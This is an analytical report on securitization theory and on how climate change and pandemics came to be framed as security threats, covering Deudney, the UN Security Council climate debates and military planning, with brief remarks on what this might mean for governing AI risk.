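# Lessons for AI from the Securitization of Climate Change and Pandemics

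## What it means to treat a problem as a security threat

In international relations, securitization is the political process of presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside normal politics. For most of the twentieth century, the issues were chiefly military. Since about 1990, politicians and scholars have argued over whether climate change and infectious disease are also security threats, and governments have sometimes treated them that way. The UN Security Council, which can bind all UN member states on matters of peace and security, has debated artificial intelligence since 2023. AI risk here means severe harm from advanced AI, whether because people misuse it, lose control of it, or gradually lose influence over their own affairs. If governments come to treat AI risk as a security threat, what does the experience with climate change and disease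 suggest will happen?

Most of the vocabulary for explaining what it means to treat a problem as a security threat comes from researchers at the Conflict and Peace Research Institute in Copenhagen, whom later writers call the Copenhagen School. They developed their ideas as the Cold War ended. Baele and Thomson recount in *Securitization Theory* that security scholars had by then split between those who wanted to study only the use of military force and those who wanted to add poverty, migration, failing states and the environment. Ole Wæver, one of the Copenhagen researchers, thought that the people calling for a wider field had not asked what makes something a security problem.

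In *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), Wæver criticized advocates of a broader concept of security for assuming that security problems exist before anyone talks about them and that more security is always better. He argued that if every human need counts as a security matter, the word loses its meaning, and a way of governing that grew out of war spreads across the whole political agenda.

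Wæver's alternative came from the philosopher J. L. Austin, who had pointed out that people perform some acts by speaking, such as making a promise or naming a ship. Wæver argued that a state representative who calls a development a security matter performs an act of the same kind, and so claims "a special right to use whatever means are necessary to block it".

Securitization theory does not claim that the threats are imaginary. *Towards a Theory of Securitization* (Stritzel, 2007) describes how the researcher stops asking whether the claim of a threat is true and asks instead what happens because someone made it. Even if the climate is warming dangerously, it remains an open question whether generals, finance ministers or environmental regulators should run the response.

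### Speaker, referent object, audience, measures

*Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), by Barry Buzan, Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, turned this idea into a sequence that researchers can trace in military, political, economic, social or environmental affairs. The sequence starts with a speaker, called the securitizing actor. Wæver had written in 1995 mainly about state elites, but the 1998 book also includes bureaucracies, lobbyists and pressure groups. The speaker claims that some danger threatens the existence of a *referent object*, which is whatever has to survive, such as a state, a population or humanity as a whole.

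The speaker makes this claim to an *audience*, the people who must accept it for it to have any effect, such as a cabinet, a parliament or the Security Council. Until the audience accepts it, the claim is only a *securitizing move*, and such moves often fail. If the audience accepts both the description of the danger and the need for urgent action, *exceptional measures* become possible, such as troop deployments, border closures or emergency spending that normal politics would not allow. On Stritzel's reading of Wæver, the main effect is that the audience comes to tolerate violations of rules that people would otherwise have obeyed.

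Suppose an unfamiliar fever is spreading abroad. A health minister who asks parliament for more nurses in the next budget is doing ordinary politics, but one who tells the cabinet that the disease could overwhelm the country within weeks, and that the borders must close tonight, is making a securitizing move. The population is the referent object, the cabinet is the audience, and closing the borders is the exceptional measure. If the cabinet refuses, the move has failed, however frightening the speech was.

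Stritzel sets out three facilitating conditions from the 1998 book that make securitization more likely to succeed. First, the speaker follows the grammar of security, claiming that survival is at stake, that the matter comes before all others, and that time is short. Second, the speaker holds a position of authority, so the audience is inclined to believe the claim. Third, the alleged threat has features that support the claim, or at least do not hinder it.

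Climate change and disease lack some of the features that make a problem easy to present as a security threat. Wæver argued that the field of security developed around contests between wills, in which one state tries to force another to give way, whereas environmental damage is mostly unintentional. A speaker who warns about it has no enemy to blame. A virus has no intentions either, but an outbreak can kill quickly enough to create the urgency that a slowly warming climate lacks. Among AI risks, a terrorist using an AI system to design a weapon fits the traditional idea of a security threat well, but a gradual loss of human influence fits it poorly.

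### Why the Copenhagen School preferred normal politics

Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde distinguish issues that governments leave alone, issues they handle through ordinary public argument, and issues they have moved into emergency mode. They generally prefer ordinary argument, and generally see *desecuritization*, the move from emergency mode back to normal bargaining, as a gain.

Their reason was that once an audience accepts that survival is at stake, there is less room to contest the policy, and the people who decide what counts as a security problem gain power from the decision. Wæver compared challenging them to playing a game in which the opponent can change the rules at any time. His clearest example was Eastern Europe during the Cold War, where communist governments regarded almost any contact between their societies and the West as potentially dangerous. Reformers made progress by persuading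 these governments to apply the word "security" to fewer things, an approach he summed up as "less security, more politics!" In his reading, the regimes collapsed from the centre in 1989 because nobody in the elite would make the call to order any longer.

That history explains much of the preference, and probably also limits how widely it applies. Regimes in Eastern Europe used the word "security" to protect themselves from changes that many of their citizens wanted. People who campaign on climate or epidemics usually have the opposite problem, because ordinary politics gives their issue low priority. Buzan, whom Wæver quotes, granted that national security has "an enormous power as an instrument of social and political mobilization", and so expected the label to persist in environmental debates. He still leaned towards putting the environment on the economic agenda rather than giving the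 state emergency powers, so that producers, consumers and tax officials would have to count environmental costs.

So the school's view is a judgement about the drawbacks of emergency politics. One can accept everything the school claims about emergency politics and still think the drawbacks are worth accepting where ordinary politics is doing nothing. Whether they are depends on what governments did after they accepted that a problem was a security threat, and the 1998 scheme needs some changes before it can describe what they did.

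### Matters of degree, and measures without speeches

In Buzan, Wæver and de Wilde's scheme, an issue is either in emergency mode or out of it, but much of what happened with climate and disease lies somewhere between. Abrahamsen (2005), in *Blair's Africa*, describes a similarly gradual change in British policy under Tony Blair's Labour government. She argues that, in the context of the war on terrorism, dealings with Africa were shifting from a category of "development/humanitarianism" towards one of "risk/fear/threat". No single declaration marks the change. She thinks the shift helped to legitimise the war and had very little to offer for Africa's development problems.

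It makes more sense to treat securitization as a continuum along which an issue can move in either direction. A government may use some security language to win a budget without suspending any rules. Mild securitization may therefore bring funding without military involvement. But it may not be stable, and officials who adopt the language to get funding may later find the military involved. This report looks for evidence of both outcomes in the climate and pandemic cases.

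A securitizing move can also stall partway. Wæver defines *security* as a recognised threat with some response, and *insecurity* as a recognised threat with no response. He contrasts both with the situation in which nobody thinks of the matter in these terms. A speaker who convinces people that they are in mortal danger but obtains no response leaves them in insecurity.

Relying on speech can also miss the ways officials treat a problem as a threat without saying so. Thierry Balzacq, whose criticisms Baele and Thomson summarise, wanted a larger role for the audience, the context and the relative power of the people involved. He and others also drew attention to practices, such as putting up a border fence, linking a security database to a non-security one, or creating a specialist agency. Officials can do these things without a minister announcing an emergency, and people may then come to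 regard migrants as a threat partly because the fence is there. Studying how climate and disease are treated as threats therefore means examining budgets, staffing, border rules and military orders as well as speeches. A leader can speak of survival and spend nothing, and an army can start planning for floods without any debate.

Stritzel adds that in real cases it is often unclear which audience counts, what follows if there are several, or when exactly an audience has been persuaded. He also asks how the model applies when the speaker is a dictator, and points out that Buzan and his colleagues describe securitization on the same page as both a single utterance and a process of building a shared understanding. The process reading is more useful for climate and disease, because those arguments ran for years and in front of several audiences. A speech in the Security Council might fail to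 persuade most of its members but still persuade a finance ministry elsewhere.

### Whose survival is at stake

The choice of referent object, the thing to be protected, largely determines which threats governments see and how they respond. In *Climate Change and Global Security* (2022), the law professor Craig Martin compares two choices for climate change. If the state is to be protected, the dangers are migration, unstable neighbours and threats to territory. Governments then prepare to defend against one another, favour adaptation at home over cutting emissions, and have less reason to cooperate, which makes climate change worse. If humanity is to be protected, the danger is warming itself, and states need to coordinate on both emissions and adaptation. Martin favours this second framing and would involve the Security Council, because it can require states to act together even when their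 other treaty obligations conflict.

Wæver's 1995 chapter contains an objection to this. He held that there is no literature, philosophy or tradition of security in non-state terms, so that "the concept of security refers to the state". He also cited the political scientist Daniel Deudney's warning that talk of national security brings us-against-them thinking with it. If they are right, even a speaker who invokes humanity will end up handing the problem to institutions whose job is to defend states.

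Martin acknowledges that invoking security often produces national security responses. He answers that the Council's powers go beyond sanctions and force, citing its resolutions on drug trafficking and terrorism. This is fairly weak support. The resolutions show that the Council can order other kinds of action, but they target hostile people whom states already wanted to stop, and a warming atmosphere is not that kind of threat. For AI, too, the response depends on what a government wants to protect. Protecting its lead over a rival gives it reason to build faster and restrict exports, while protecting humanity gives it reason to agree on limits with that rival.

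### Four outcomes, and the difficulty of crediting the label

Comparing the cases requires something to compare, and four outcomes cover most of what people hoped for or feared:

- **Money raised.** Whether new funding followed the security claim, and where it went.
- **Cooperation gained.** Whether states shared information, accepted common rules or pooled resources that they had previously kept to themselves.
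- **Coercion or exclusion.** Whether soldiers, closed borders or export bans followed, and who bore the burden of them.
- **Duration.** How long any of these effects lasted.

It is hard to judge whether an issue's staying on the security agenda longer counts as success. The Copenhagen School sees a return to ordinary politics as a good outcome, but for a health ministry that has to pay laboratory staff every year, it may mean the funding has ended.

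Showing that the security label caused any of these outcomes is harder than recording them. A severe epidemic prompts both alarmed speeches and large budgets, and some of the money would have come without the speeches. A government may also decide to act for commercial or diplomatic reasons and then use security language to defend the decision. Campaigners usually make humanitarian and economic arguments in the same months as security ones, often to the same people, so the effect of the security argument is hard to isolate.

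The definitions also make it hard to test whether securitization affects spending. If a researcher counts a securitizing move as successful only when emergency spending follows, that spending cannot be evidence that the move worked. Researchers also cannot compare budgets before and after the audience was persuaded unless they know when that happened. Another difficulty is that there are only a handful of cases, which scholars chose partly because something dramatic happened in them.

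Some inferences are still safer than others. Money that a government committed before anyone made the security argument cannot be a result of that argument. Cabinet and parliamentary records sometimes show which argument persuaded the doubters. The form of a response is probably better evidence than its size, since the severity of an outbreak can explain why a government spent a great deal but does much less to explain why it sent soldiers when doctors were asking for nurses. Where several diseases competed for the same funds, differences in how governments treated them that don't match the differences in deaths also suggest that the security label had an effect, though there may be other causes.

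The table lists the main cases. Each date is when the security argument reached the forum named, though in several cases the argument is older.

| Case | Date | Forum | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | 2007 onwards | UN Security Council | No resolution devoted to climate; armed forces took it into their planning |
| HIV/AIDS | 2000 | UN Security Council | Resolution 1308 and more aid money; the security argument later lost support |
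| SARS, a respiratory disease | 2003 | World Health Organization (WHO) | Travel warnings, then new binding rules on outbreaks in 2005 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 2014 | UN Security Council | Resolution 2177; foreign governments sent troops |
| COVID-19 | 2020 | WHO and national governments | Closed borders and vaccine hoarding; COVAX, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, fell short |

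## Why Daniel Deudney opposed calling environmental damage a national security threat

Americans were arguing over whether environmental damage belongs under national security more than twenty years before the Security Council first debated climate change in 2007. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose warning about us-against-them thinking Wæver cited, made probably the most complete case that it does not. He published it in the journal *Millennium* in 1990 and a shorter version in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1991. Deudney wanted governments to do far more about the environment, but he thought environmentalists were borrowing a way of thinking that would work against them.

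### The case for redefining security

The best-known article on the other side was *Redefining Security*, by Jessica Tuchman Mathews, vice president of the World Resources Institute, an environmental think tank, and a former member of the US National Security Council staff. Mathews (1989) pointed out that Americans had already broadened the idea of national security in the 1970s to include international economics. She wanted to broaden it again to include resources, population and the environment.

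Mathews expected few wars directly over the environment. She thought environmental decline mostly weakens a country's economy, which then leads to political instability. In the Philippines, the government gave loggers concessions of less than ten years, although a second-growth forest takes 30 to 35 years to mature, so loggers had no reason to replant. The country's closed forest shrank from 17 million hectares early in the century to 1.2 million. Mathews thought policies like this, together with rapid population growth, did much to cause the economic decline that brought down Ferdinand Marcos.

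The four steps she considered most important were an end to the production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the chemicals that damage the ozone layer), a plan for tropical forests, family planning, and a ten-year US energy policy. None of them needed soldiers. She wanted the word "security" to give them a higher priority. She noted that governments had built the postwar institutions after a major war, and that change on the same scale would be harder without such a turning point.

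Richard Ullman had made the case before her, arguing in 1983 that a narrow focus on military threats led governments to neglect worse dangers. According to Geoffrey and David Dabelko's 1995 review for the Wilson Center, he defined a threat to national security as something that drastically degrades people's quality of life "over a relatively brief span of time", or that significantly narrows the choices open to a government or to private groups. The first half of that definition fits an epidemic better than it fits a slowly warming climate. Norman Myers, who also wrote on the subject in 1989, later went further, defining security as human wellbeing, including access to water, food, shelter, health care and employment.

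Deudney thought the idea that environmental damage threatened national security was already affecting budgets. Congress had just adopted Senator Sam Nunn's $200 million proposal to use military facilities for environmental monitoring and research, and Senator Al Gore had proposed a "strategic environment initiative".

### Four differences between pollution and war

Deudney's first claim was that environmental damage and violence have too little in common to share one label. He compared the kind of threat each poses, its scope and source, how intentional it is, and the organizations that deal with it.

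Deudney accepted that environmental damage, like war, can kill. But disease, ageing and accidents also routinely kill, and people did not call them security threats. They called a hurricane a natural disaster. Like Wæver, he thought that a term covering every harm to human well-being would stop being useful. His point about ordinary usage is weaker now, since the Security Council took up HIV/AIDS in 2000 and Ebola in 2014. His point about usefulness has held up better. According to the Dabelkos, writers by the mid-1990s were using "environmental security" for anything from pollution by armies to sustainable development in general. But that point works best against a definition as wide as Myers's. Ullman's is narrower and would leave out most accidents and all ageing.

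Deudney argued that there is nothing particularly national about environmental damage. Much of it crosses borders, and even "international" is often the wrong word, because the people who cause the harm and the people who suffer it live in the same country. Mathews would have agreed with most of this. She wrote that Bangladesh could not prevent its floods without help from Nepal and India, and that no nation could protect itself from what others did to the atmosphere. From much the same facts about borders, she concluded that security had to become less national, while he concluded that environmentalists should avoid the word "security".

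The difference in intention, which Wæver also stressed, is the strongest of the four. The only deliberate environmental harm Deudney recognized was damage done for military purposes. A government that keeps emitting after scientists have explained the harm is arguably no longer innocent, but it still isn't trying to hurt anyone. That matters because the main tools of national security work by changing an opponent's mind. A threat of retaliation can deter an invasion, but it is hard to see how it would make a country's cars and cement works cleaner.

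Finally, Deudney compared the organizations involved. Armies are secretive, hierarchical and centralized, and they train their professionals to kill, while cleaning up the environment involves nearly everyone, because it means changing how people build houses, farm land and treat waste. The early American record only partly confirms his worry. By 1995 the Defense Department had an office for environmental security, and Congress had allocated over $420 million to a strategic environmental research programme. The Dabelkos report that the office worked mainly on cleaning up after the armed forces and making their future activities greener, and that an intelligence task force looked for ways to release secret data to scientists. This work was useful and did not turn soldiers into environmental police, but it did little about the causes of deforestation or warming. Some critics saw the whole effort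 as a way for security agencies to protect their budgets after the Cold War.

### Urgency, and the need for an enemy

Deudney took seriously the argument that the national security label might be worth using to get people to act, even if pollution is nothing like war. He conceded that national security thinking produces "an enviable sense of urgency" and a willingness to make personal sacrifices. But he objected that such feelings don't last, while environmental protection requires permanent changes in behaviour. He expected "a cycle of arousal and somnolence" and thought crash programmes were often bad. His examples were the synthetic fuels programme, the proposed "energy mobilization board" and the very complicated system of price controls that the United States produced during the energy crisis of the 1970s.

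Three failures from a single crisis are not much evidence, and there are counterexamples. The Dabelkos mention that President Eisenhower justified the interstate highways as critical to national defence, and that Congress funded education through the National Defense Education Act of 1958. Some programs that governments justify on security grounds evidently outlast the fear that prompted them. The Cold War held the attention of American governments for four decades, but it involved an opponent whose actions kept renewing the fear, and pollution involves no such opponent.

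Deudney also relied on the lack of an opponent for his second claim, that appeals to the nation would undermine the sense of common fate that environmental cooperation needs. He cited the historian Michael Howard, who held that national self-consciousness is very difficult to create without a war. If so, a campaigner who appeals to national security also appeals to the distinction between friend and foe, but with pollution "we" are the enemy. Deudney worried that citizens would resent foreign pollution more than their own, so that Americans would be more concerned about deforestation in Brazil than about centuries of deforestation in North America. He thought that, at the absurd extreme, a state might intervene in a neighbouring country because of the damage there.

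Much later, *Reading Old Magazines* (2009), published by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, responded to the fear of intervention. It argued that the second Iraq war had soured Americans and others on preventive war, so nobody was likely to invade a country over pollution. This reply is fairly weak because it depends on the mood of one decade and doesn't address the more ordinary danger that people blame foreigners and do nothing at home.

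Academic writing provides some evidence of that habit. Barnett (2000), in *Destabilizing the Environment-Conflict Thesis*, complained that nearly all work on environmental conflict assumes that people in poor countries will turn violent when resources run short, but rarely assumes the same about people in rich ones. He thought the resulting fears served the security agenda of industrialized countries, and he asked whose peace and security the writers had in mind. He was criticizing scholars, so his paper does not show that voters think this way. But those scholars had mostly set out to help the environment, and many still ended up describing the poor as a threat.

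### The ozone layer as a test

Governments had dealt with one global environmental problem quickly without calling it a security threat. *A Greening of National Security?*, in the *Wilson Quarterly*, summarized a 1995 article about this by Marc Levy, who taught politics at Princeton. Levy placed acid rain very far down the list of threats to national security because the things it damaged, such as trees and sport fishing, were far from vital interests. He acknowledged that ozone depletion and catastrophic warming came closest to being direct threats to the United States, but he saw no benefit in calling them security threats because the label would not change the analysis or the remedy.

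He thought that calling environmental damage a security threat could even do harm, because an alarm draws the attention of Congress and the public to the costs of acting as well as to the danger. Levy suggested that the American response to ozone depletion in the late 1980s may have been so effective because people saw the problem as a "public health and chemical hazard problem". He also cited a 1987 study by the Environmental Protection Agency, which found that the public's ranking of environmental risks had little to do with how serious they were. If the public came to treat every international ecological problem as a security matter, officials would probably have to work on the wrong ones.

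The ozone agreement is a single case, and there are other explanations for its success. Mathews attributed its speed largely to the cooperation of the companies that made CFCs, which she described as a single, minor class of chemicals. Carbon dioxide comes from nearly every part of an economy, and its producers have been far less cooperative. There was also plenty of alarm about ozone. In 1985, British scientists announced a hole in the ozone layer the size of a continent, which shocked other scientists because no theory had predicted it. So the ozone case is good evidence that states can cooperate quickly without a security label, but much weaker evidence that the label would have slowed them down.

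### Would environmental damage cause wars?

Deudney's third claim was that environmental damage was unlikely to cause wars between states. Many people used the security label because they expected it to cause wars. He granted that Germany and Japan had fought partly for resources in the Second World War, but he thought conditions had changed. World trade let countries buy what they lacked, occupying a hostile population had become very difficult, and industry could increasingly replace scarce materials with common ones. He treated Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990 as a rare exception, since Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and Kuwait had a tiny army and enormous oil reserves.

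He then went through the ways in which people expected environmental damage to lead to war:

- **Water.** Rivers cross borders and some regions are short of water. But large dams are easy targets, so neighbours who share a river can each do great damage to the other and have good reason to avoid fighting.
- **Poverty.** Falling living standards might cause revolutions and then wars. Deudney admitted that earlier depressions support this, but he argued that poorer countries can afford less military force. He quoted the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought that military aggression comes from "full bellies, not empty ones".
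- **Shifts in power.** Uneven damage might tempt stronger states to attack weaker ones. Yet the economic positions of Germany and Japan had changed enormously since 1945 without a war.
- **Cross-border pollution.** A polluter usually harms its own people too, so the winners and losers don't divide neatly by country. Any state industrialized enough to matter for the global climate is also a poor target for military coercion.

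Thomas Homer-Dixon, a political scientist in Toronto, asked a wider question in *On the Threshold* (Homer-Dixon, 1991), which looked at any conflict with a substantial probability of violence, including conflict inside countries. He proposed that environmental damage would hit poor countries first and have four social effects there: less food production, economic decline, displacement of people, and disrupted social relations. These could then lead to ethnic clashes, insurgencies and disputes between states. He did not think the links were automatic, and cited William Durham's research on the 1969 "Soccer War" between El Salvador and Honduras. Durham had found that large landowners pushing small farmers off the land did more to drive migration than population growth did, though many people had blamed the war on overpopulation.

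Homer-Dixon then led a project of case studies whose results partly supported both him and Deudney. The Dabelkos report that by 1994 he had found scarcity to be a strong underlying cause of conflict within countries, but few cases supported the idea that states fight wars over renewable resources. He also played down how much climate change would contribute in the coming decades. Because he had deliberately chosen countries where he expected to find a link, the small number of interstate cases is stronger evidence against such wars, and the evidence on internal conflict is weaker than it looks.

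Barnett thought the whole literature was driven more by theory than by evidence. He complained that writers confused economic resources such as oil, which have prices and substitutes, with environmental problems such as pollution, which usually don't. He found that supposed water wars tended to be about something else, and that water was as likely to support peace as to cause violence. But he accepted that Homer-Dixon had shown water to be an important factor in violence within countries.

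### What researchers think now

*Climate as a risk factor for armed conflict* (Mach, Kraan and colleagues, 2019) is the most careful attempt to settle whether climate contributes to armed conflict. The study brought together eleven experienced researchers who had reached different conclusions in their earlier work. Each gave an interview lasting six to eight hours, and the group then met for two days. They considered only organized armed conflict within countries.

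The experts' best estimates were that climate had influenced between 3% and 20% of conflict risk over the past century. They also ranked sixteen causes of conflict, placing climate low for influence and first for uncertainty. The four that stood out were low socioeconomic development, weak state capability, inequality between groups, and a recent history of violence.

On average, the experts thought that climate had substantially raised the risk in 5% of conflicts so far. They put the probability of a substantial increase at 13% if the world warms by about 2°C and at 26% if it warms by about 4°C, with individual estimates for 4°C ranging from 10% to 50%. These figures assume that societies stay at today's level of development, so they are an imperfect guide to the future. The experts also estimated a 67% chance that investment in known remedies could reduce the climate-related part of the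 risk, falling to 57% at 4°C.

The sixth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's scientific body on climate, is broadly consistent with this. Pacillo, Loboguerrero and colleagues (2022) quote its judgement that climate has a "relatively weak" influence on conflict compared with other socioeconomic factors. *Should the Security Council Engage with Implications of Climate Change*, from the Norwegian research institute NUPI, quotes the IPCC's expectation that extreme weather will increasingly affect violence within states at higher levels of warming. The IPCC had only medium confidence that risks to peace will grow as the planet warms.

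Later reviews have moved somewhat towards Homer-Dixon's view. *The impacts of climate change on violent conflict risk* (2024) reports that most experts and studies now agree that climate change raises the risk of violence, usually by worsening conflicts where the risk is already high. Older studies looked for a general association and often found none, while newer ones use more detailed data and take local conditions into account. The review describes four pathways: economic shocks, agricultural decline, competition for natural resources, and migration. Three of them closely match effects Homer-Dixon proposed in 1991.

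Researchers are less sure how these pathways work. In *Directions for Research on Climate and Conflict*, Mach, Adger and colleagues (2020) considered economic shocks the most plausible route, partly because a farmer who has lost a harvest gives up less by joining a rebellion. They also warned that researchers tend to study places where data are available or the conflict is famous, such as Kenya and Syria, and need to look at places that stayed peaceful after a shock. This problem remains in newer work. *Climate Variability, Communal Violence, and Population Health in Africa's Arc of Instability* (2026) covers 47 studies, 16 of them on Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, which were already violent.

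Causation also runs the other way. *The nexus of climate and conflict in the Lake Chad Region* (2025) describes how conflict makes it harder for people to cope with a changing climate, which in turn makes peace harder to reach. This makes it harder to say how much of the violence climate has caused.

### How much depends on the word "national"

Almost all of this evidence concerns violence inside countries, so it does not directly test Deudney's claim about wars between states. Homer-Dixon's case studies are more relevant to that claim, and they support it. But Deudney also wrote that national security has traditionally centred on organized violence, and civil war is organized violence. If civil war counts as a security problem, environmental damage contributes modestly to that problem, and warming will probably increase its contribution.

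Deudney replied that disasters in poor regions barely affect the rest of the world, citing Idi Amin's rule in Uganda, the Khmer Rouge's murder of an estimated two million Cambodians, and the advance of the Sahara. This is plausible if the concern is the security of the United States, but it would mean little to a herder in Mali, and it isn't always true of neighbouring countries. The Dabelkos cite Bangladeshis who fled famine and overcrowding for the Indian states of Assam and Tripura, where violence followed and relations between India and Bangladesh suffered.

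The Dabelkos also noticed that critics of environmental security mostly attack *national* security, which is easier to criticize than Mathews's global version. If the aim is to protect humanity, it no longer matters that pollution crosses borders, and there is less reason to fear that citizens will blame foreigners. The objections about intention, organizations and short-lived urgency apply to both versions.

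Washington adopted the label anyway. CNAS concluded in 2009 that "Mathews won", because Congress and the executive branch increasingly required the Defense Department to include the environment in its planning. That shows the idea was popular, but not that it helped the environment. In 1997, the Carnegie Endowment named Ullman, who had done as much as anyone to start the argument, as perhaps the most notable of the writers who had narrowed or withdrawn their earlier proposals to redefine security broadly.

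## How climate change stalled in the Security Council and became a matter of military planning

The wider idea of security that had caught on in Washington reached the UN Security Council on 17 April 2007, when the Council held its first debate on climate change. Five of the Council's fifteen members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) are permanent, and each can veto a resolution. Britain held the presidency that month and called the debate. Margaret Beckett, the British foreign secretary, warned of mass migration and of competition for food, water and energy. She said the issue was "our collective security" and not narrow national security, a position close to Mathews's global version of the argument.

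Developing countries were on both sides of the debate, in which more than fifty delegations spoke (United Nations, *Security Council Holds First-Ever Debate on Impact of Climate Change*, 2007). China's representative said the Council lacked the professional competence to handle climate change. Pakistan, speaking for the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, accused the Council of encroaching on bodies such as the General Assembly, where every state has a vote. But Papua New Guinea, speaking for the Pacific islands, said climate change was no less threatening to small islands than guns and bombs were to large nations. The islanders wanted the Council to keep the subject under review and consider the legal consequences for a state that loses its land, not to negotiate emission cuts.

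Germany brought the subject back to the Council in July 2011. Marcus Stephen, the president of Nauru, asked members to formally recognise climate change as a threat to international peace and security as great as nuclear proliferation or terrorism, and to request a special representative. According to the United Nations' *Security Council, in Statement, Says ‘Contextual Information’ on Possible Security Implications* (2011), they agreed only on a presidential statement, which needs the consent of all fifteen members. It expressed concern that climate change "may, in the long run, aggravate certain existing threats" and asked the secretary-general to include contextual information about it in his reports. Stephen's request was an almost pure example of a securitizing move, but the Council accepted a claim too hedged to prompt urgent action.

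The Council went further when it dealt with particular places. In 2017, resolution 2349 named climate change among the causes of instability in the Lake Chad Basin, where the armed group Boko Haram was active. By 2021 the Council had also asked for attention to climate risks in Somalia, Mali, Darfur, South Sudan and Iraq, among others, and the UN mission in Somalia had its own staff working on them. Russia and China did not block these passages, probably because each applied to a place already on the Council's agenda and gave the Council no general authority over climate.

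### The veto of December 2021

Ireland and Niger tried to turn this practice into a general policy. The UN Security Council's *Draft resolution* (2021) would have given the secretary-general two years to report on climate risks in the countries and regions on the Council's agenda. The UN would have made those risks "a central component" of its conflict-prevention strategies, and peacekeepers would have received training within existing budgets. The draft would not have required any state to cut emissions or accept troops.

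The Council voted on 13 December 2021. Twelve members voted in favour, India and Russia voted against, and China abstained (UN Security Council, verbatim record of the *8926th meeting*, 2021). Because Russia is a permanent member, its vote defeated the draft. Of the UN's 193 members, 113 had co-sponsored it. Vassily Nebenzia, the Russian ambassador, asked about the other 80, which he said "did not support" it, but two of them, Kenya and Viet Nam, voted for it.

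India's ambassador, T. S. Tirumurti, asked what states could do through the Council that they could not do under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), the 1992 treaty under which nearly all countries negotiate climate policy by consensus. If the Council took over, he said, a few states would be free to decide for everyone. The sponsors had tried to meet this objection by naming the Convention and the Paris Agreement as the primary forums for negotiation. Niger's ambassador added that the Council had adopted resolutions on COVID-19 even though the World Health Organization exists. That is a good answer to the claim that the Council may never act on a subject another body handles, but it does less to address India's worry that a modest first resolution would make a stronger one easier. Martin wants the Council involved because it can bind states, which is roughly what India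 feared.

Developing countries also suspected rich ones of diverting attention from their own obligations. Tirumurti pointed out that many Council members were among the main contributors to historical emissions, and he demanded $1 trillion in climate finance from developed countries. China invoked "common but differentiated responsibilities", the principle that every state must act but those that industrialised first must do more, and suggested that the Council monitor whether developed countries kept their promises. The complaint was most telling from Kenya's ambassador, who had voted for the draft. He said that some of its strongest supporters had backed the reversal of earlier commitments at the Glasgow climate summit a month before, and he wondered what had changed. China is in a weaker position to complain. According to a United Nations summary of a 2025 Council meeting, the American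 delegate said that one permanent member, obviously meaning China, produces more than 26 per cent of global greenhouse gas emissions.

Nebenzia mainly feared intervention. Because climate change affects the whole world, he argued, anyone could use it as a pretext for putting an unwelcome government on the Council's agenda, and he called the draft a "ticking time bomb". The draft gave little basis for this fear, since it told UN missions to stay within their existing mandates and coordinate with host countries. The UN press office's *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Integrating Climate-Related Security Risk* describes the Council as acting under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter that covers sanctions and force, but the draft does not invoke Chapter VII. Russia's concern for sovereignty is hard to take at face value because it invaded Ukraine ten weeks later. Smaller states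 may have shared the fear more sincerely.

Russia and China also questioned the evidence. China called the path from climate change to security risks "far from clear", and Russia said the draft would distract the Council from the real causes of wars. The experts convened by Mach and colleagues would partly agree, since they ranked climate low among the causes of armed conflict. But the draft asked for better data and analysis, so doubts about the evidence were a reason to support it. The three governments offered a resolution on the Sahel alone that treated climate as one problem among several.

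### What armed forces did with the "threat multiplier"

Defence ministries could plan for a warmer world without the Council's permission. In 2007 a panel of retired American generals and admirals called climate change a "threat multiplier", meaning that it worsens existing causes of conflict but does not cause war by itself. CNA, a research organisation that works for the US military, had convened the panel. Sherri Goodman, who led the project, had run the Pentagon's environmental security office in the 1990s. The phrase spread quickly, and Achim Steiner, the head of the UN Environment Programme, used it in the Council's 2011 debate.

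The idea fits the research on conflict better than talk of climate wars does. It also suits defence ministries, because it implies that their existing missions will become harder or more frequent, and leaves the causes of warming to others. Much of their planning has concerned their own property. Hurricane Michael damaged most of the buildings at Tyndall Air Force Base in Florida in 2018, and flooding can make bases on low coasts unusable. Planners have also had to consider whether vehicles and troops can work in greater heat, which fuels will be available, and how often governments will send soldiers to help after floods and fires. Not all of them welcomed disaster relief work. Australia's Defence Strategic Review of 2023 recognised climate change as a national security issue, but said the armed forces should be the last resort for disaster relief at home.

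Almost all of this work is adaptation to climate change. Duncan McLaren and Olaf Corry, who study climate policy and international security, review it in *Our Way of Life is not up for Negotiation!* (2023) and report that armed forces are protecting their bases and operations from climate impacts. When armed forces cut emissions, they tend to do so in ways that affect neither military effectiveness nor the defence industry's profits. Other scholars call this the "climatization" of security, because security institutions build climate change into their planning and gain a new justification for what they already do. Despite Deudney's worry, armed forces mostly left environmental policy alone and worked on their own resilience.

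NATO followed the same pattern. It adopted an action plan on climate change and security in 2021, and in 2022 its members called climate change "a defining challenge of our time" in their Strategic Concept, the document that sets the alliance's purpose. The emissions target NATO then announced covered its own headquarters and facilities, not its members' armed forces.

### Migrants as victims and as a threat

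Migration has been part of the security argument from the start. In the 2007 debate, an Italian minister cited an estimate that environmental damage might displace 50 million people by 2010, and said the resulting poverty would help rebels and terrorists find recruits. Nobody can say whether the estimate proved correct, because people who leave a failing farm usually have several reasons for going, and no census counts them as climate migrants.

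Papua New Guinea raised migration in the same debate, but with a different referent object. Its representative worried about islanders who would lose their homes and might face resentment where they settled. The remedy for them is help with relocation or fewer emissions elsewhere. In 2021 the British prime minister, Boris Johnson, told the Council that climate change would send "huddled masses" to "our borders". He presented the receiving country as the one in danger, and it can respond with border guards without cutting emissions.

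### Whether the label changed emissions policy

McLaren and Corry conclude that attempts to securitize climate change have so far failed to restrain rising emissions. That alone is weak evidence about the security label, since nothing else had stopped global emissions from rising either. The timing of policy is a little more informative. The European Union agreed to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 in March 2007, a few weeks before Beckett's debate, so the Council cannot have prompted it. Matt McDonald, a professor of international relations at the University of Queensland, found that in the early 2000s European governments were beginning to recognise climate change as a security issue, but rarely, if ever, gave this as a reason for emission targets or for measures such as carbon prices and investment in renewable energy.

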